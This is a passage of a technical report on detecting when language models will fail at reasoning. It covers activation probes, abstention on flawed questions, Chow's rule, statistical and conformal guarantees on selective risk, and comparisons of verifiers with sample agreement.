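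For research, a model also has to judge whether a result is new. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, describes an exercise in which teams of specialists used Mythos on biology problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes its conclusion that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". The model tended to overrate small variations on existing work, so users still need to search the literature, as was required for Aletheia's Erdős solutions.

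## Do a model's activations reveal failures it does not report?

To choose each word, a model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, in every layer. These may contain signs of a coming failure that don't appear in the model's text, including its stated confidence. Researchers try to detect such signs with probes, like the one Mishra and colleagues used to predict sensitivity to irrelevant details. Running a probe takes almost no computation, but it requires access to the activations.

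### How to build a probe

A researcher gives the model a set of problems and records its activations at one layer and one position in the text, often the last token of the question. The model then answers, and a grader labels each problem as solved or failed. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, use one of the simplest classifiers. They average the activations over the solved problems ($\mu_s$) and over the failed ones ($\mu_f$), and score a new problem with activations $h$ by

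$$w = \mu_s - \mu_f, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{\bigl(h - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_s+\mu_f)\bigr)\cdot w}{\|w\|}$$

The score is positive if $h$ is closer to the average activation for solved problems than to the average for failed ones. Other researchers use logistic regression, which fits the weights to the labels and returns a probability. Researchers have to test either kind of probe on problems they didn't use to build it.

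A probe can score well on test data without detecting anything about the model's ability. Suppose the problems come from a school test, which the model always passes, and a research collection, which it always fails. A probe that only identified each problem's source would score perfectly. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes this flaw in studies that take each type of reasoning from a different benchmark. To control for it, a study needs a second classifier trained only on surface features, such as the question's length, topic and vocabulary. Only the probe's advantage over that classifier is evidence about the activations.

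### A warning before the reasoning starts

The most impressive results come from *Stop Before You Fail* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which tested four open reasoning models on about 120 competition mathematics questions. Linear classifiers predicted with 97% to 99% accuracy whether a model would solve a question, using the model's activations at the last token of the question, before any reasoning. Classifiers given only the competition a question came from reached 63% to 67%, and those given features such as length and notation reached 56% to 72%.

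When the probe predicted failure, the researchers made the model begin its response by saying that the question was beyond its capability and then give a short outline of an approach. This method flagged 97% to 99% of the questions the model would have failed and at most 4% of those it would have solved. Accuracy fell by at most 3.1 percentage points.

The paper's headline saving of 63% to 94% of tokens covers only the failed questions. It also uses the better of two monitors for each model, and one of these counts confident and doubtful phrases instead of using a probe. Across all questions, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the probe saved 6% to 42% of tokens.

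The accuracy figures are probably also too high, because only about two dozen questions, a fifth of the 120, were used for testing. When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested within one larger set, accuracy was 70% to 89% on the school problems of GSM8K and 77% to 94% on programming problems. For programming, counting phrases in the first 2% of the reasoning was more accurate than the probe, at 97% to 100%.

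They also trained classifiers on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard expert test, and these flagged at least 90% of the failed questions in GSM8K and AIME. But the evaluation did not measure false alarms, so a classifier that flagged every question would have scored 100%.

### Competence or difficulty

A probe could predict a model's failures just by detecting which problems are hard for people. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) examined this with school competition problems that have difficulty ratings based on students' results. Probes predicted those ratings with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, where 1 means the same order, but predicted the model's own success rate at only 0.40 to 0.64. A classifier given only the question's words reached 0.25 to 0.47 for the success rate, so the activations did add information. The success probe also predicted the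 model's failures better than the students' ratings did, so it used information beyond human difficulty.

However, the signal weakened as the model reasoned for longer. The table shows how well three classifiers predicted whether a majority vote of five answers from GPT-OSS-20B would be correct, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems.

| Reasoning effort | Model's accuracy | Discrimination: linear probe | Discrimination: non-linear probe | Discrimination: words only |
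|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

One plausible reason is that activations at the end of a question can reflect the kind of problem, but not what the model will find in thousands of words of reasoning. The non-linear probe recovered much of the loss on this task, but at high effort it was far worse than the linear probe at predicting success rates (0.11 against 0.40), so it isn't a reliable fix.

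Zhang and colleagues also reported an accuracy of 98% for several models, including GPT-OSS-20B. A classifier with that accuracy would normally have a discrimination of about 0.98 or more, well above any figure in the table. The two studies used different questions, but Lugoloobi and colleagues tested on more than 6,000, so their lower figures are a better guide to what a probe can do before the model starts reasoning.

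Testing a probe on subjects it wasn't trained on is another way to find out what it detects. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on trivia questions for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Without retraining, the probes had a discrimination of 0.73 to 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in and 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums. On GSM8K, where problems take several steps of reasoning, they scored close to chance, at 0.50 to 0.60, and more training examples did not help. A classifier given only the question's text did slightly better than the probe on trivia for five of the six models, but much worse on cities and sums. The activations therefore seem to contain a fairly general signal of whether the model has a fact, but that signal is little help in predicting whether the model can reason its way to an answer.

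Probes can transfer within mathematics. In *Knowing When to Quit*, a non-linear probe transferred between GSM8K and olympiad problems without retraining and beat all the alternatives the researchers tried. But transfer may depend on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe for a Llama model kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome when tested on new question sets, while the probes for a Gemma and a Qwen model did worse than that guess on average.

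A probe may also pick up the model's own judgment, which is misleading when it is wrong. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) trained probes to predict whether reasoning was valid, leaving out the cases that fooled the model. The probes were accurate on cases similar to the training ones, but no better than chance, or worse, on those that fooled the model. If this holds more widely, probes will miss the confident errors for which a user most needs an outside warning.

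### Capability gaps and near misses

A user who learns that an answer is wrong still has to decide whether to try again or give the problem to someone else. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, tested whether activations can help with this. They split each attempt into steps. At every second step or so they let the model continue 8 or 16 times, and the share of correct continuations estimates $V_t$, the chance of still succeeding after step $t$. The best chance at that step or any later one is

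$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

A wrong attempt is a capability gap if $V_0^*$ is at most 0.1, meaning success was unlikely from the start. It is a near miss if $V_t^*$ stays above 0.1 to the end. The remaining attempts, which the researchers call PITs, could have succeeded up to a certain step but not after it, for example because of a sign error that the model never corrected.

They trained probes with three kinds of supervision: whether the final answer was right, the share of continuations that succeeded, and the step after which recovery failed. The data were 144,000 attempts at hard mathematics problems from each of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B.

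The probe trained on final answers read a whole attempt and had a discrimination of 0.81 for both models. A classifier with eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often it backtracked, reached 0.77 to 0.78. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance that only a difference of at least 0.05 would count, and the probe did not achieve it. It was well calibrated, but at a threshold of 50% it still let most wrong answers through:

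| Type of failure (Qwen3-8B) | Share of wrong attempts | Missed warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 53% | 80% |
| PIT | 38% | 81% |
| Near miss | 9% | 47% |

About 83% of all attempts were correct, so a calibrated probe puts the chance of success below half only when there is strong evidence of failure. A higher threshold would catch more errors but raise more false alarms. More worryingly, the probe missed far more failures on problems that were out of reach than on those where another attempt might have worked.

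This order depends partly on how the researchers trained the probe. A second probe, trained on whether continuations succeeded, used the same activations but reversed the order, rating PITs less likely to be correct than near misses. The probes' training also differed in other ways, so the labels may not be the only cause of the reversal.

Another classifier separated capability gaps from PITs with a discrimination of 0.72 for the larger model, compared with 0.67 for the best method that did not use activations. The classifier works only on attempts already known to be wrong, and its discrimination is too low for anyone to tell from it whether trying again is worthwhile.

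For Qwen3-4B, a probe trained to find the step where an attempt became unrecoverable did no better than a rule that used only the attempt's length. The rule came within two steps of the right one in 46.9% of PITs. The probe averaged 46.3% and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. Combining five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one of two training set-ups. Noisy labels may explain part of the failure, since each was estimated from a small number of continuations.

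A search that used the continuations themselves came within two steps of the right step in 80% of cases. But it reused the estimates that had defined the right step. Telling which continuations succeed also requires the correct answer, so a user could not run the search on an open problem.

### Flawed questions that models still answer

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* that models often fail to abstain even when their activations show that a question has no answer. They gave five open reasoning models mathematics problems with missing, ambiguous or unrealistic information, and told them to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. The models did so in only 17% to 54% of cases. Sometimes they invented the missing information, as when one added a $9.99 shipping charge that the question never mentioned. In other cases they kept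 returning to the flaw until they ran out of tokens.

The researchers interrupted the failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that had run out of tokens, the model said "I don't know" at least once when interrupted. It could often explain the flaw too, though the researchers told it that the question was unanswerable when they asked for the explanation. For most models, a probe that averaged its readings over the reasoning could distinguish flawed from sound questions with over 80% accuracy by the end. Some of this accuracy may come from surface features, since some problems were made unanswerable by deleting the question itself.

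To narrow the gap, Liu and colleagues had the system intervene when the probe detected a likely flaw. The system inserted an instruction to stop and say "I don't know" if any information was missing, and encouraged the model to finish early.

| Model | Abstention on flawed questions | Accuracy on sound questions |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% → 61% | 62% → 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% → 74% | 70% → 67% |
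| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% → 74% | 70% → 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% → 75% | 61% → 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 78% | 67% → 65% |

This is a large gain for a loss of at most 2.5 percentage points in accuracy. The instruction was essential, because when the system only made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B stop early, invented answers rose from 25% to 35% of its responses to flawed questions. The probe also helped, since using the model's own interim "I don't know" as the trigger raised that model's abstention only to 42%. However, some abstentions were not based on the actual flaw. Qwen3-14B abstained on 78% of the flawed questions but correctly identified the flaw in 69%.

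### A possible mechanism

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, propose an explanation for the gap. A language model scores every possible next token. They take the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer and subtract the highest among those that would begin an abstention, such as "I don't know":

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in \text{answer}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \text{abstain}} z_t(x)$$

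A positive $\Delta$ predicts that the model will answer, and the sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. Each part of the network adds its output to a running total, so $\Delta$ can be divided into contributions from individual parts.

To find which parts of the network matter, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each part. They trained the gates to raise $\Delta$ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, while also pushing every gate open in one run and closed in another. The proposed circuit consists of the parts whose gates resisted this pressure, about 5% of the network in a typical model. Across ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the parts that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers than those that promote abstention, which were often too weak to reverse the result.

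Strengthening the abstention parts up to threefold reduced the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised the share of answerable questions on which they abstained from 32.0% to 41.5%. If the two kinds of question were equally common, total errors would hardly change, so the intervention made the models more cautious but no better at telling the two kinds apart.

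A small network that took the circuit's separate contributions as input did improve the decision, raising accuracy from 69.2% to 81.4% and cutting unnecessary abstention from 32.0% to 12.7%. If there were equal numbers of both kinds of question, these figures imply that answers to unanswerable questions fell only to about 24.5%, so most of the gain came from fewer unnecessary abstentions. Using the same number of randomly chosen parts gave 69.4% accuracy, which supports the choice of circuit. But an existing detector that used the full activations reached 79.2%, so isolating the circuit added only about two points. On two new sets of questions, the small network beat the models' own decisions by 6.9 points on average.

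Nguyen and colleagues studied only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones, and measured the decision before the model wrote its first word. A reasoning model writes thousands of words before it answers, and the balance between the two groups of parts could change many times as it writes.

### Missing information and excessive difficulty

A model can find a missing premise by reading carefully, because the defect is in the question itself. If a problem is well-posed but too hard, the model may have to attempt it to find out whether it can solve it.

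The experiments suggest that models treat flawed questions differently from questions that are too hard for them. Liu and colleagues' models abstained on some flawed questions when told that they could. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar prompt with questions that were too hard, telling four models in a system prompt that some problems might be beyond their capability. None of the models abstained on any question it got wrong. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and prompts. Still, a developer who has taught a model to reject flawed questions has to test separately whether it abstains on sound questions that it can't solve.

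## What can a rule for abstaining guarantee?

Probes, votes, verifiers and stated confidence can all give an answer a score. To turn the score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold below which the system abstains. The best threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention. With enough graded examples, the threshold can also come with a guarantee about the error rate.

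### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs $L$, an abstention costs $d$ and a correct answer costs nothing. If an answer is right with probability $p$, giving it costs $(1-p)L$ on average. The system should therefore answer when

$$(1-p)L < d, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 1 - \frac{d}{L}$$

C. K. Chow worked out this rule in 1957 for machines that recognize characters. If a wrong answer costs €100 and an abstention costs €20, because a person then has to solve the problem, the system should answer only when $p$ is above 80%.

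The rule needs the true probability that an answer is correct, so poor calibration can make it expensive. The invented Models A, B and C from the start of the report each get 60 of 100 questions right if they never abstain. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 60%, so it always abstains, which costs €2,000. Model B gives 90% to 50 answers, of which five are wrong, and abstains on the rest, which costs €1,500. Model C ranks its answers as Model B does, but it gives 99% to those 50 and 90% to the rest, so it answers everything, which costs €4,000. Raising the threshold to 95% would cut Model C's cost to €1,500.

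Even a perfect signal has to abstain often if the model is usually wrong. Let $\pi$ be the share of the model's answers that are correct and $\alpha$ the highest selective risk the user will accept. At least $1-\alpha$ of the accepted answers must be correct, and there are only $\pi$ correct answers to accept, so

$$\text{coverage} \le \frac{\pi}{1-\alpha}$$

If selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, is limited to 10%, a model that is right 60% of the time can answer at most 67% of the questions, and one that is right 2% of the time can answer at most 2.2%. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives an equivalent bound and shows that a system must abstain even more if its signal ranks answers imperfectly. A system that keeps selective risk low on problems beyond the model's competence will therefore decline almost all of them.

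### The risk-coverage curve

A user who can't put a price on errors can look at the whole range of thresholds instead. The procedure is to rank the answers by score, accept the highest one, then the highest two, and so on, and record the selective risk each time. Suppose that five ranked answers are right, right, wrong, right and wrong:

| Answers accepted | Coverage | Selective risk | Selective risk with perfect ranking |
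|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 80% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 40% | 40% |

Researchers often summarize the curve by its average height. With $n$ answers, *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) defines the area under the curve as

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R\!\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

where $R(k/n)$ is the selective risk when the system accepts the top $k$ answers. It is 0.197 for the example and 0.13 for a perfect ranking of the same answers. A lower area is better, but it averages over coverages that a user may never choose.

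Signals with few possible values make the curve ambiguous. If 40 of 100 answers share the top score, a threshold can accept all 40 or none, and the researcher has to decide how to draw the curve in between. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) shows that this choice can change which method ranks first. On text classification with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreement among samples ranked first with a score of 0.814 (higher is better) when the researchers joined the points with straight lines, and fourth with 0.703 when they used steps. The score of a method based on sampled stated confidences hardly changed, from 0.795 to 0.790, but its rank rose from third to first.

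### Sixty answers without an error

To set a threshold, a developer needs a calibration set, a collection of questions on which graders have marked the model's answers right or wrong. Suppose the developer fixes a threshold in advance, 60 of these answers pass it, and all 60 are correct. The observed selective risk is zero, but the true risk on future questions could be higher.

Let $R$ be the true risk. If the accepted answers are independent, the chance of seeing no errors among 60 is $(1-R)^{60}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

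$$R = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

If the true selective risk were above 4.9%, the chance of seeing no errors would have been less than 5%. The developer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 4.9%. The 95% refers to the procedure, which would give a correct limit at least 95% of the time if repeated with many calibration sets.

A single error among the 60 raises the limit to about 7.7%. Guaranteeing a risk below 1% takes 299 accepted answers without an error, and guaranteeing one below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Only accepted answers count, so a signal that accepts one answer in five needs about 300 graded questions to produce 60. Even 60 is a lot for research proofs, which need experts to grade them. DeepMind's *First Proof* experiment produced only 12 graded candidates.

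The same calculation shows how little a perfect score on a small test can guarantee. In *LLMs as a Jury*, a panel of four models was unanimous on a third of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, and all ten answers were correct. With so few answers, the upper limit on the risk of error is still 26%. On MATH-500, the panel was unanimous on 85% of the problems and right on 99.5% of those. That is about two errors in 425 answers, which gives a more useful limit of about 1.5%. Both limits assume that the researchers chose the unanimity rule before seeing the results.

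### Choosing among several thresholds

Developers usually want to try several thresholds and keep the one that accepts the most answers. This weakens the guarantee, because a bad threshold may produce no errors by luck. If the true risk is 5%, a set of 60 accepted answers contains no errors 4.6% of the time. If a developer tried 20 such thresholds and each accepted a separate set of 60 answers, at least one set would be error-free 61% of the time. In practice the sets overlap, so the chance is lower, but the limit of 4.9% no longer holds. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the risk of a threshold selected on calibration data as a separate statistical question.

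Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a simple solution. The developer lists $K$ thresholds before looking at the grades and allows a total error probability of $\delta$, say 5%. For each threshold $t$, the program computes an upper limit $B$ on the selective risk, using a stricter error probability of $\delta/K$. It then accepts as many answers as the target $\alpha$ allows:

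$$\hat{t} = \max\{\,t : B(t;\,\delta/K) \le \alpha\,\}$$

Here $t$ is the highest uncertainty the system will accept, so the largest $t$ gives the highest coverage. The chance that any of the $K$ limits is wrong is at most $\delta$, so the guarantee holds whichever threshold the program picks. With 20 thresholds, 60 accepted answers without an error give a limit of 9.5%, compared with 4.9% for a single threshold.

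$B$ can be the exact binomial limit used in the 60-answer example, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. Dong and Shinnou also consider Hoeffding's bound, which has a simpler formula:

$$B = \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\gamma)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the observed risk among $n$ accepted answers and $\gamma$ is the error probability. For 60 error-free answers and $\gamma = 0.05$, it gives 15.8%, so it is far more cautious than the exact limit.

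The guarantee depends on the model and its settings staying the same, and on future questions coming from the same source as the calibration questions. Dong and Shinnou describe the condition on questions as exchangeability, meaning that every order of the examples is equally likely, but their proof uses the stronger condition that the examples are independent. The guarantee also covers only errors as the graders define them. On TriviaQA, an answer counted as correct if its wording was similar enough to the reference answer.

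Dong and Shinnou tested the method on seven small models, using semantic entropy as the signal and averaging over 100 random splits of the data. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Qwen2.5-14B was wrong 16.8% of the time. With a target of 5% and the exact limit, it answered 66% of the questions, and 4.4% of those answers were wrong. Vicuna-7B was wrong 41% of the time, and the method never found a threshold that met the target. Finding no threshold is a useful result, as is abstention in Rump's method when an approximate inverse is too poor to support a bound.

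For Vicuna-13B, the program found a threshold in only 14 of the 100 splits, and the average risk in those splits was 5.5%, above the target. One possible reason is that the experiments did not follow the theorem. The program tried every score in the calibration set as a threshold and used $\delta$ each time instead of $\delta/K$. Dong and Shinnou justify this by a method that tests thresholds in a fixed order, but that method has to stop at the first failure, and their published algorithm keeps going. More generally, when a program rarely finds a threshold, it tends to succeed on splits where the calibration set happens to make the risk look low.

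### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction methods rest on a ranking argument. Suppose a developer has collected 99 wrong answers and their confidence scores. If the next wrong answer comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 5% chance of being in the top five. A system that accepts only answers scoring above the fifth-highest of the 99 will let through at most 5% of wrong answers on average. The argument assumes only that the 100 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

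However, the guarantee only limits the share of wrong answers that are accepted, so most accepted answers can still be wrong. Suppose the same threshold accepts 5% of wrong answers and half of correct ones. If only 2% of the model's answers are correct, 83% of the accepted answers will be wrong, even though the guarantee holds. Other conformal methods give the user a set of responses that very probably contains an acceptable one, but the user still has to find it.

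Conformal abstention is meant to limit the selective risk itself. Standard conformal risk control, which limits an average loss, requires the loss to move in only one direction as the threshold changes. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that selective risk can move in both directions, because accepting a correct answer lowers it and accepting a wrong one raises it. In the five-answer example, the risk rises to 33% and then falls to 25%. The standard theorem therefore doesn't apply directly, and developers need another argument, such as the binomial limits above.

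Some methods adjust the threshold while the system is in use. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) treats the choice of threshold as a bandit problem, in which a program learns from the results of its own choices. The paper converts a limit on how much the program loses while learning into a limit on selective risk. The method works even when the feedback is partial and adversarial, but someone has to keep supplying that feedback while the system is in use.

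Tuning a threshold on held-out examples does not by itself provide any of these guarantees. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tunes its thresholds this way and explicitly does not claim conformal validity for the resulting risk.

### Two kinds of promise

An a posteriori error bound applies to the answer a program has just computed. For a linear system, the residual and the condition number limit the error in that one solution. A statistical guarantee applies to the average over many accepted answers. Suppose 3% of a system's accepted answers are to torque problems in which the model leaves out the angle, as Llama did, and the rest are correct. The selective risk is 3%, which satisfies a limit of 4.9%, but everyone who asks one of these torque problems gets a wrong answer without warning.

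| Method | What it needs | What it promises | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A posteriori error bound | A residual, a stability constant and a class of problems | The error in this answer is below the bound | Computing the constant; sometimes there is no bound |
| One threshold, fixed in advance | Independent graded answers from the same source as future ones | With 95% confidence, the selective risk is below a limit | 60 error-free accepted answers for a limit of about 5%, or 299 for 1% |
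| Best of $K$ listed thresholds | The same, with the list fixed before grading | The same, for whichever threshold the program picks | More graded answers as $K$ grows |
| Conformal limit on missed warnings | Exchangeable wrong answers | On average, at most 5% of wrong answers get through | At least 19 graded wrong answers; no limit on selective risk |

Statistical guarantees have an important advantage for reasoning because they need neither a stability constant nor a good signal. The guarantee would hold even if the scores were random, but the program would then rarely find a threshold that met a strict target. A better signal lets the system answer more questions. However, the graded answers have to resemble future ones, so the guarantee no longer applies when the problems change.

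### The gap from ideal selection

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far a signal falls short of a perfect one. If a model's overall accuracy is $a$, a perfect signal makes all accepted answers correct as long as the coverage $c$ is at most $a$. At higher coverage, the accuracy among accepted answers is $a/c$. The gap $\Delta(c)$ is this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy among accepted answers. Model B has an overall accuracy of 60%, so its ideal accuracy at 50% coverage is 100%. Its actual accuracy at that coverage is 90%, so the gap is 10 percentage points.

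They prove an upper limit on the gap with five terms:

$$\Delta(c) \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

The Bayes term covers questions whose answers can't be predicted with certainty from the question alone. It should be zero for a well-posed mathematics problem, but ambiguity can make it positive. The approximation term covers errors that the best possible model would not make. The ranking term measures the accuracy lost because the signal ranks some likely errors above likely correct answers. The statistical term comes from having only $n$ graded examples, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The last term covers practical problems, mainly imperfect training and distribution shift. The terms can affect one another, so they give a budget for the gap rather than an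 exact account of its causes.

Recalibration can't reduce the ranking term if it preserves the order of the scores. Suppose a developer replaces every score $s$ with $\phi(s)$, where $\phi$ is an increasing function. The same 50 answers still score highest, so at 50% coverage the system accepts the same answers and makes the same errors. This holds at every coverage. Relabelling can therefore turn Model C into Model B without changing which 50 answers come first.

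Temperature scaling, the most common recalibration method, is a partial exception. It rescales the scores of all the possible answers to a question before converting them to probabilities, which can change how questions rank by their top probability. Suppose a model gives the three options in one question probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, and those in another 48%, 26% and 26%. Halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. The top probabilities become 51% and 63%, so the order reverses. Rabanser and Papernot consider the improvements from such reordering real but small. In their experiments on image classification, temperature scaling improved calibration considerably but left the gap almost unchanged, while averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most. Recalibration that sorts scores into a few groups can make selection worse,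 because it creates ties.

They also suggest a test for whether a better ranking is possible. A developer trains a second predictor to forecast the model's errors. If it predicts them better than the model's own confidence does, the ranking can still improve.

Part of the gap on multiple-choice questions comes from lucky guesses. Althoubi points out that no signal computed from a model's output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly, where guessing would score 25%. If it either knows an answer or guesses at random, about half of its correct answers were guesses, and no signal could have a discrimination above 0.735. Its agreement score had a discrimination of 0.605, which is less poor relative to this ceiling than to a perfect 1.

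### Signals at the same coverage

Any signal can look reliable if it accepts very few answers, so a fair comparison must use the same coverage, or share of answers accepted, for every signal. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for answers to MATH-500 from five versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. Its system, PriceCheck, chooses among 23 rules that rely mainly on solving the problem again. One rule generates new solutions until three agree with the proposed answer or three disagree.

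The table compares PriceCheck with several verifiers and two signals from the model's own probabilities. It shows how many wrong answers each signal accepted at the same coverage, totaled over 15 splits of the data. It also shows the highest average coverage each achieved with a target selective risk of 1.5%, counting a split as zero coverage if the signal failed to qualify.

| Signal | Wrong answers accepted | Coverage at the 1.5% target |
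|---|---|---|
| PriceCheck (mainly fresh solutions) | 44 | 76.1% |
| Model asked to judge the solution | 60 | 71.9% |
| Trained step-level verifier | 97 | 66.6% |
| Math-Shepherd, an older step-level verifier | 164 | 7.6% |
| Trained verifier of whole solutions | 195 | 10.2% |
| Average log-probability of the solution's tokens | 295 | 0% |
| Model's probability of "Yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 372 | 0% |

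Judging by the size of the test sets, accepting answers at random would have let through roughly 450 errors, so the model's own "Yes" was only slightly better than chance. The model said "Yes" to 72.5% of correct answers but also to 54.5% of wrong ones. A fresh solution matched 80.2% of correct answers and only 9.0% of wrong ones, so a match multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by about nine.

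But a fresh solution took 5,384 tokens on average, while the probability signals required no new text. A check that uses fewer tokens reconstructs the reasoning behind an answer and tests whether another model can recover the answer from it. It took 1,034 tokens and multiplied the odds by about 6.5. PriceCheck can run such a check first and generate fresh solutions only for the unclear cases.

PriceCheck's advantage depends on the target. At 2%, the judging model covered slightly more questions than PriceCheck, 80.8% against 78.9%. At 0.5%, only PriceCheck qualified, and in five of the 15 splits. With 23 rules to choose from, qualifying at 1.5% requires at least 406 accepted answers, even if none is wrong. Several of these answers address the same problem, so they are not independent. Lee and colleagues found that counting each problem once widened the risk limits but preserved PriceCheck's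 lead over the trained step-level verifier. Only 4.3% of the original answers were wrong, so the study compares signals on problems mostly within the models' competence.

### A verifier against agreement

*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tested a different kind of verifier on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives an answer supported by three to five claims, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 can accept the argument, reject it or challenge a claim. The system reports an answer only if Haiku accepts the argument and Sonnet never changed the answer.

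| Condition for reporting an answer | Model calls | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet plays both roles in one call | 1 | 63% | 16.1% |
| Haiku accepts | about 3 | 77% | 15.8% |
| Haiku accepts after at least one challenge | about 6 | 65% | 10.1% |
| Eight samples all agree | 8 | 72% | 8.5% |
| Three copies of Sonnet agree after a debate | 9 | 95% | 14.3% |

Agreement clearly beats the six-call verifier, with higher coverage and lower risk. It also beats the three-call verifier, which accepts about ten more answers. All eight samples agreed on 142 questions, and 130 of those answers were correct. If agreement accepted ten more answers and all were wrong, 85.5% of its accepted answers would still be correct, against 84.2% for the three-call verifier. Some of this advantage comes from better answers rather than better selection, because majority voting raised accuracy on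 all questions to 83.3%, while the verifier's system scored 76.8%.

The verifier used less than half as many calls as the agreement method, and many of them went to a cheaper model. Sedoc and colleagues did not test agreement among only three samples, so their results don't show which method is better when both use the same amount of computation.

The two signals make partly different mistakes, so combining them helps. On the 107 questions that both agreement and the six-call verifier accepted, 96.3% of answers were correct, compared with 77.1% on the 35 questions that only agreement accepted. The four errors among the 107 put the upper limit on the risk at about 8%, but this limit is optimistic because the researchers formed the combination after collecting the results.

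A verifier also needs enough knowledge to generate useful questions. With the same two models on Humanity's Last Exam, 15% of accepted answers were correct, compared with 22% of those not accepted.

### Signals for the same computation

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence with agreement for equal numbers of samples, using three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions. For several samples, stated confidence is the average across those that gave the majority answer. The combined signal is the average of this figure and the agreement. The table gives the discrimination of each signal.

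| Subject | Stated confidence, 1 sample | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples | Combined, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other sciences | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

On average, the combined signal with two samples beat either signal alone with eight, using a quarter of the computation. Agreement between two samples is crude because they can only match or differ. Stated confidence adds finer distinctions, particularly among questions where the samples match. There were some exceptions to the average. On 60 AIME problems, agreement between two samples had a discrimination of 0.826, against 0.672 for stated confidence.

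Adding more signals does not always help. Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals on MATH-500 and found no average gain over agreement alone on the other four benchmarks. That study used eight samples, so agreement was already a strong signal, and its six signals did not include a stated percentage. Ding compared agreement, stated confidence and the model's probability that its answer was true on 50 GPQA Diamond questions, too few to show which worked best.

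Token probabilities are especially unreliable for reasoning models. Althoubi's combination treated a high probability for the answer's tokens as evidence that Qwen3-8B was correct when reasoning was off, but as evidence that it was wrong when reasoning was on. Once a chain of reasoning has reached an answer, the model will write that answer with high probability whether or not it is right.

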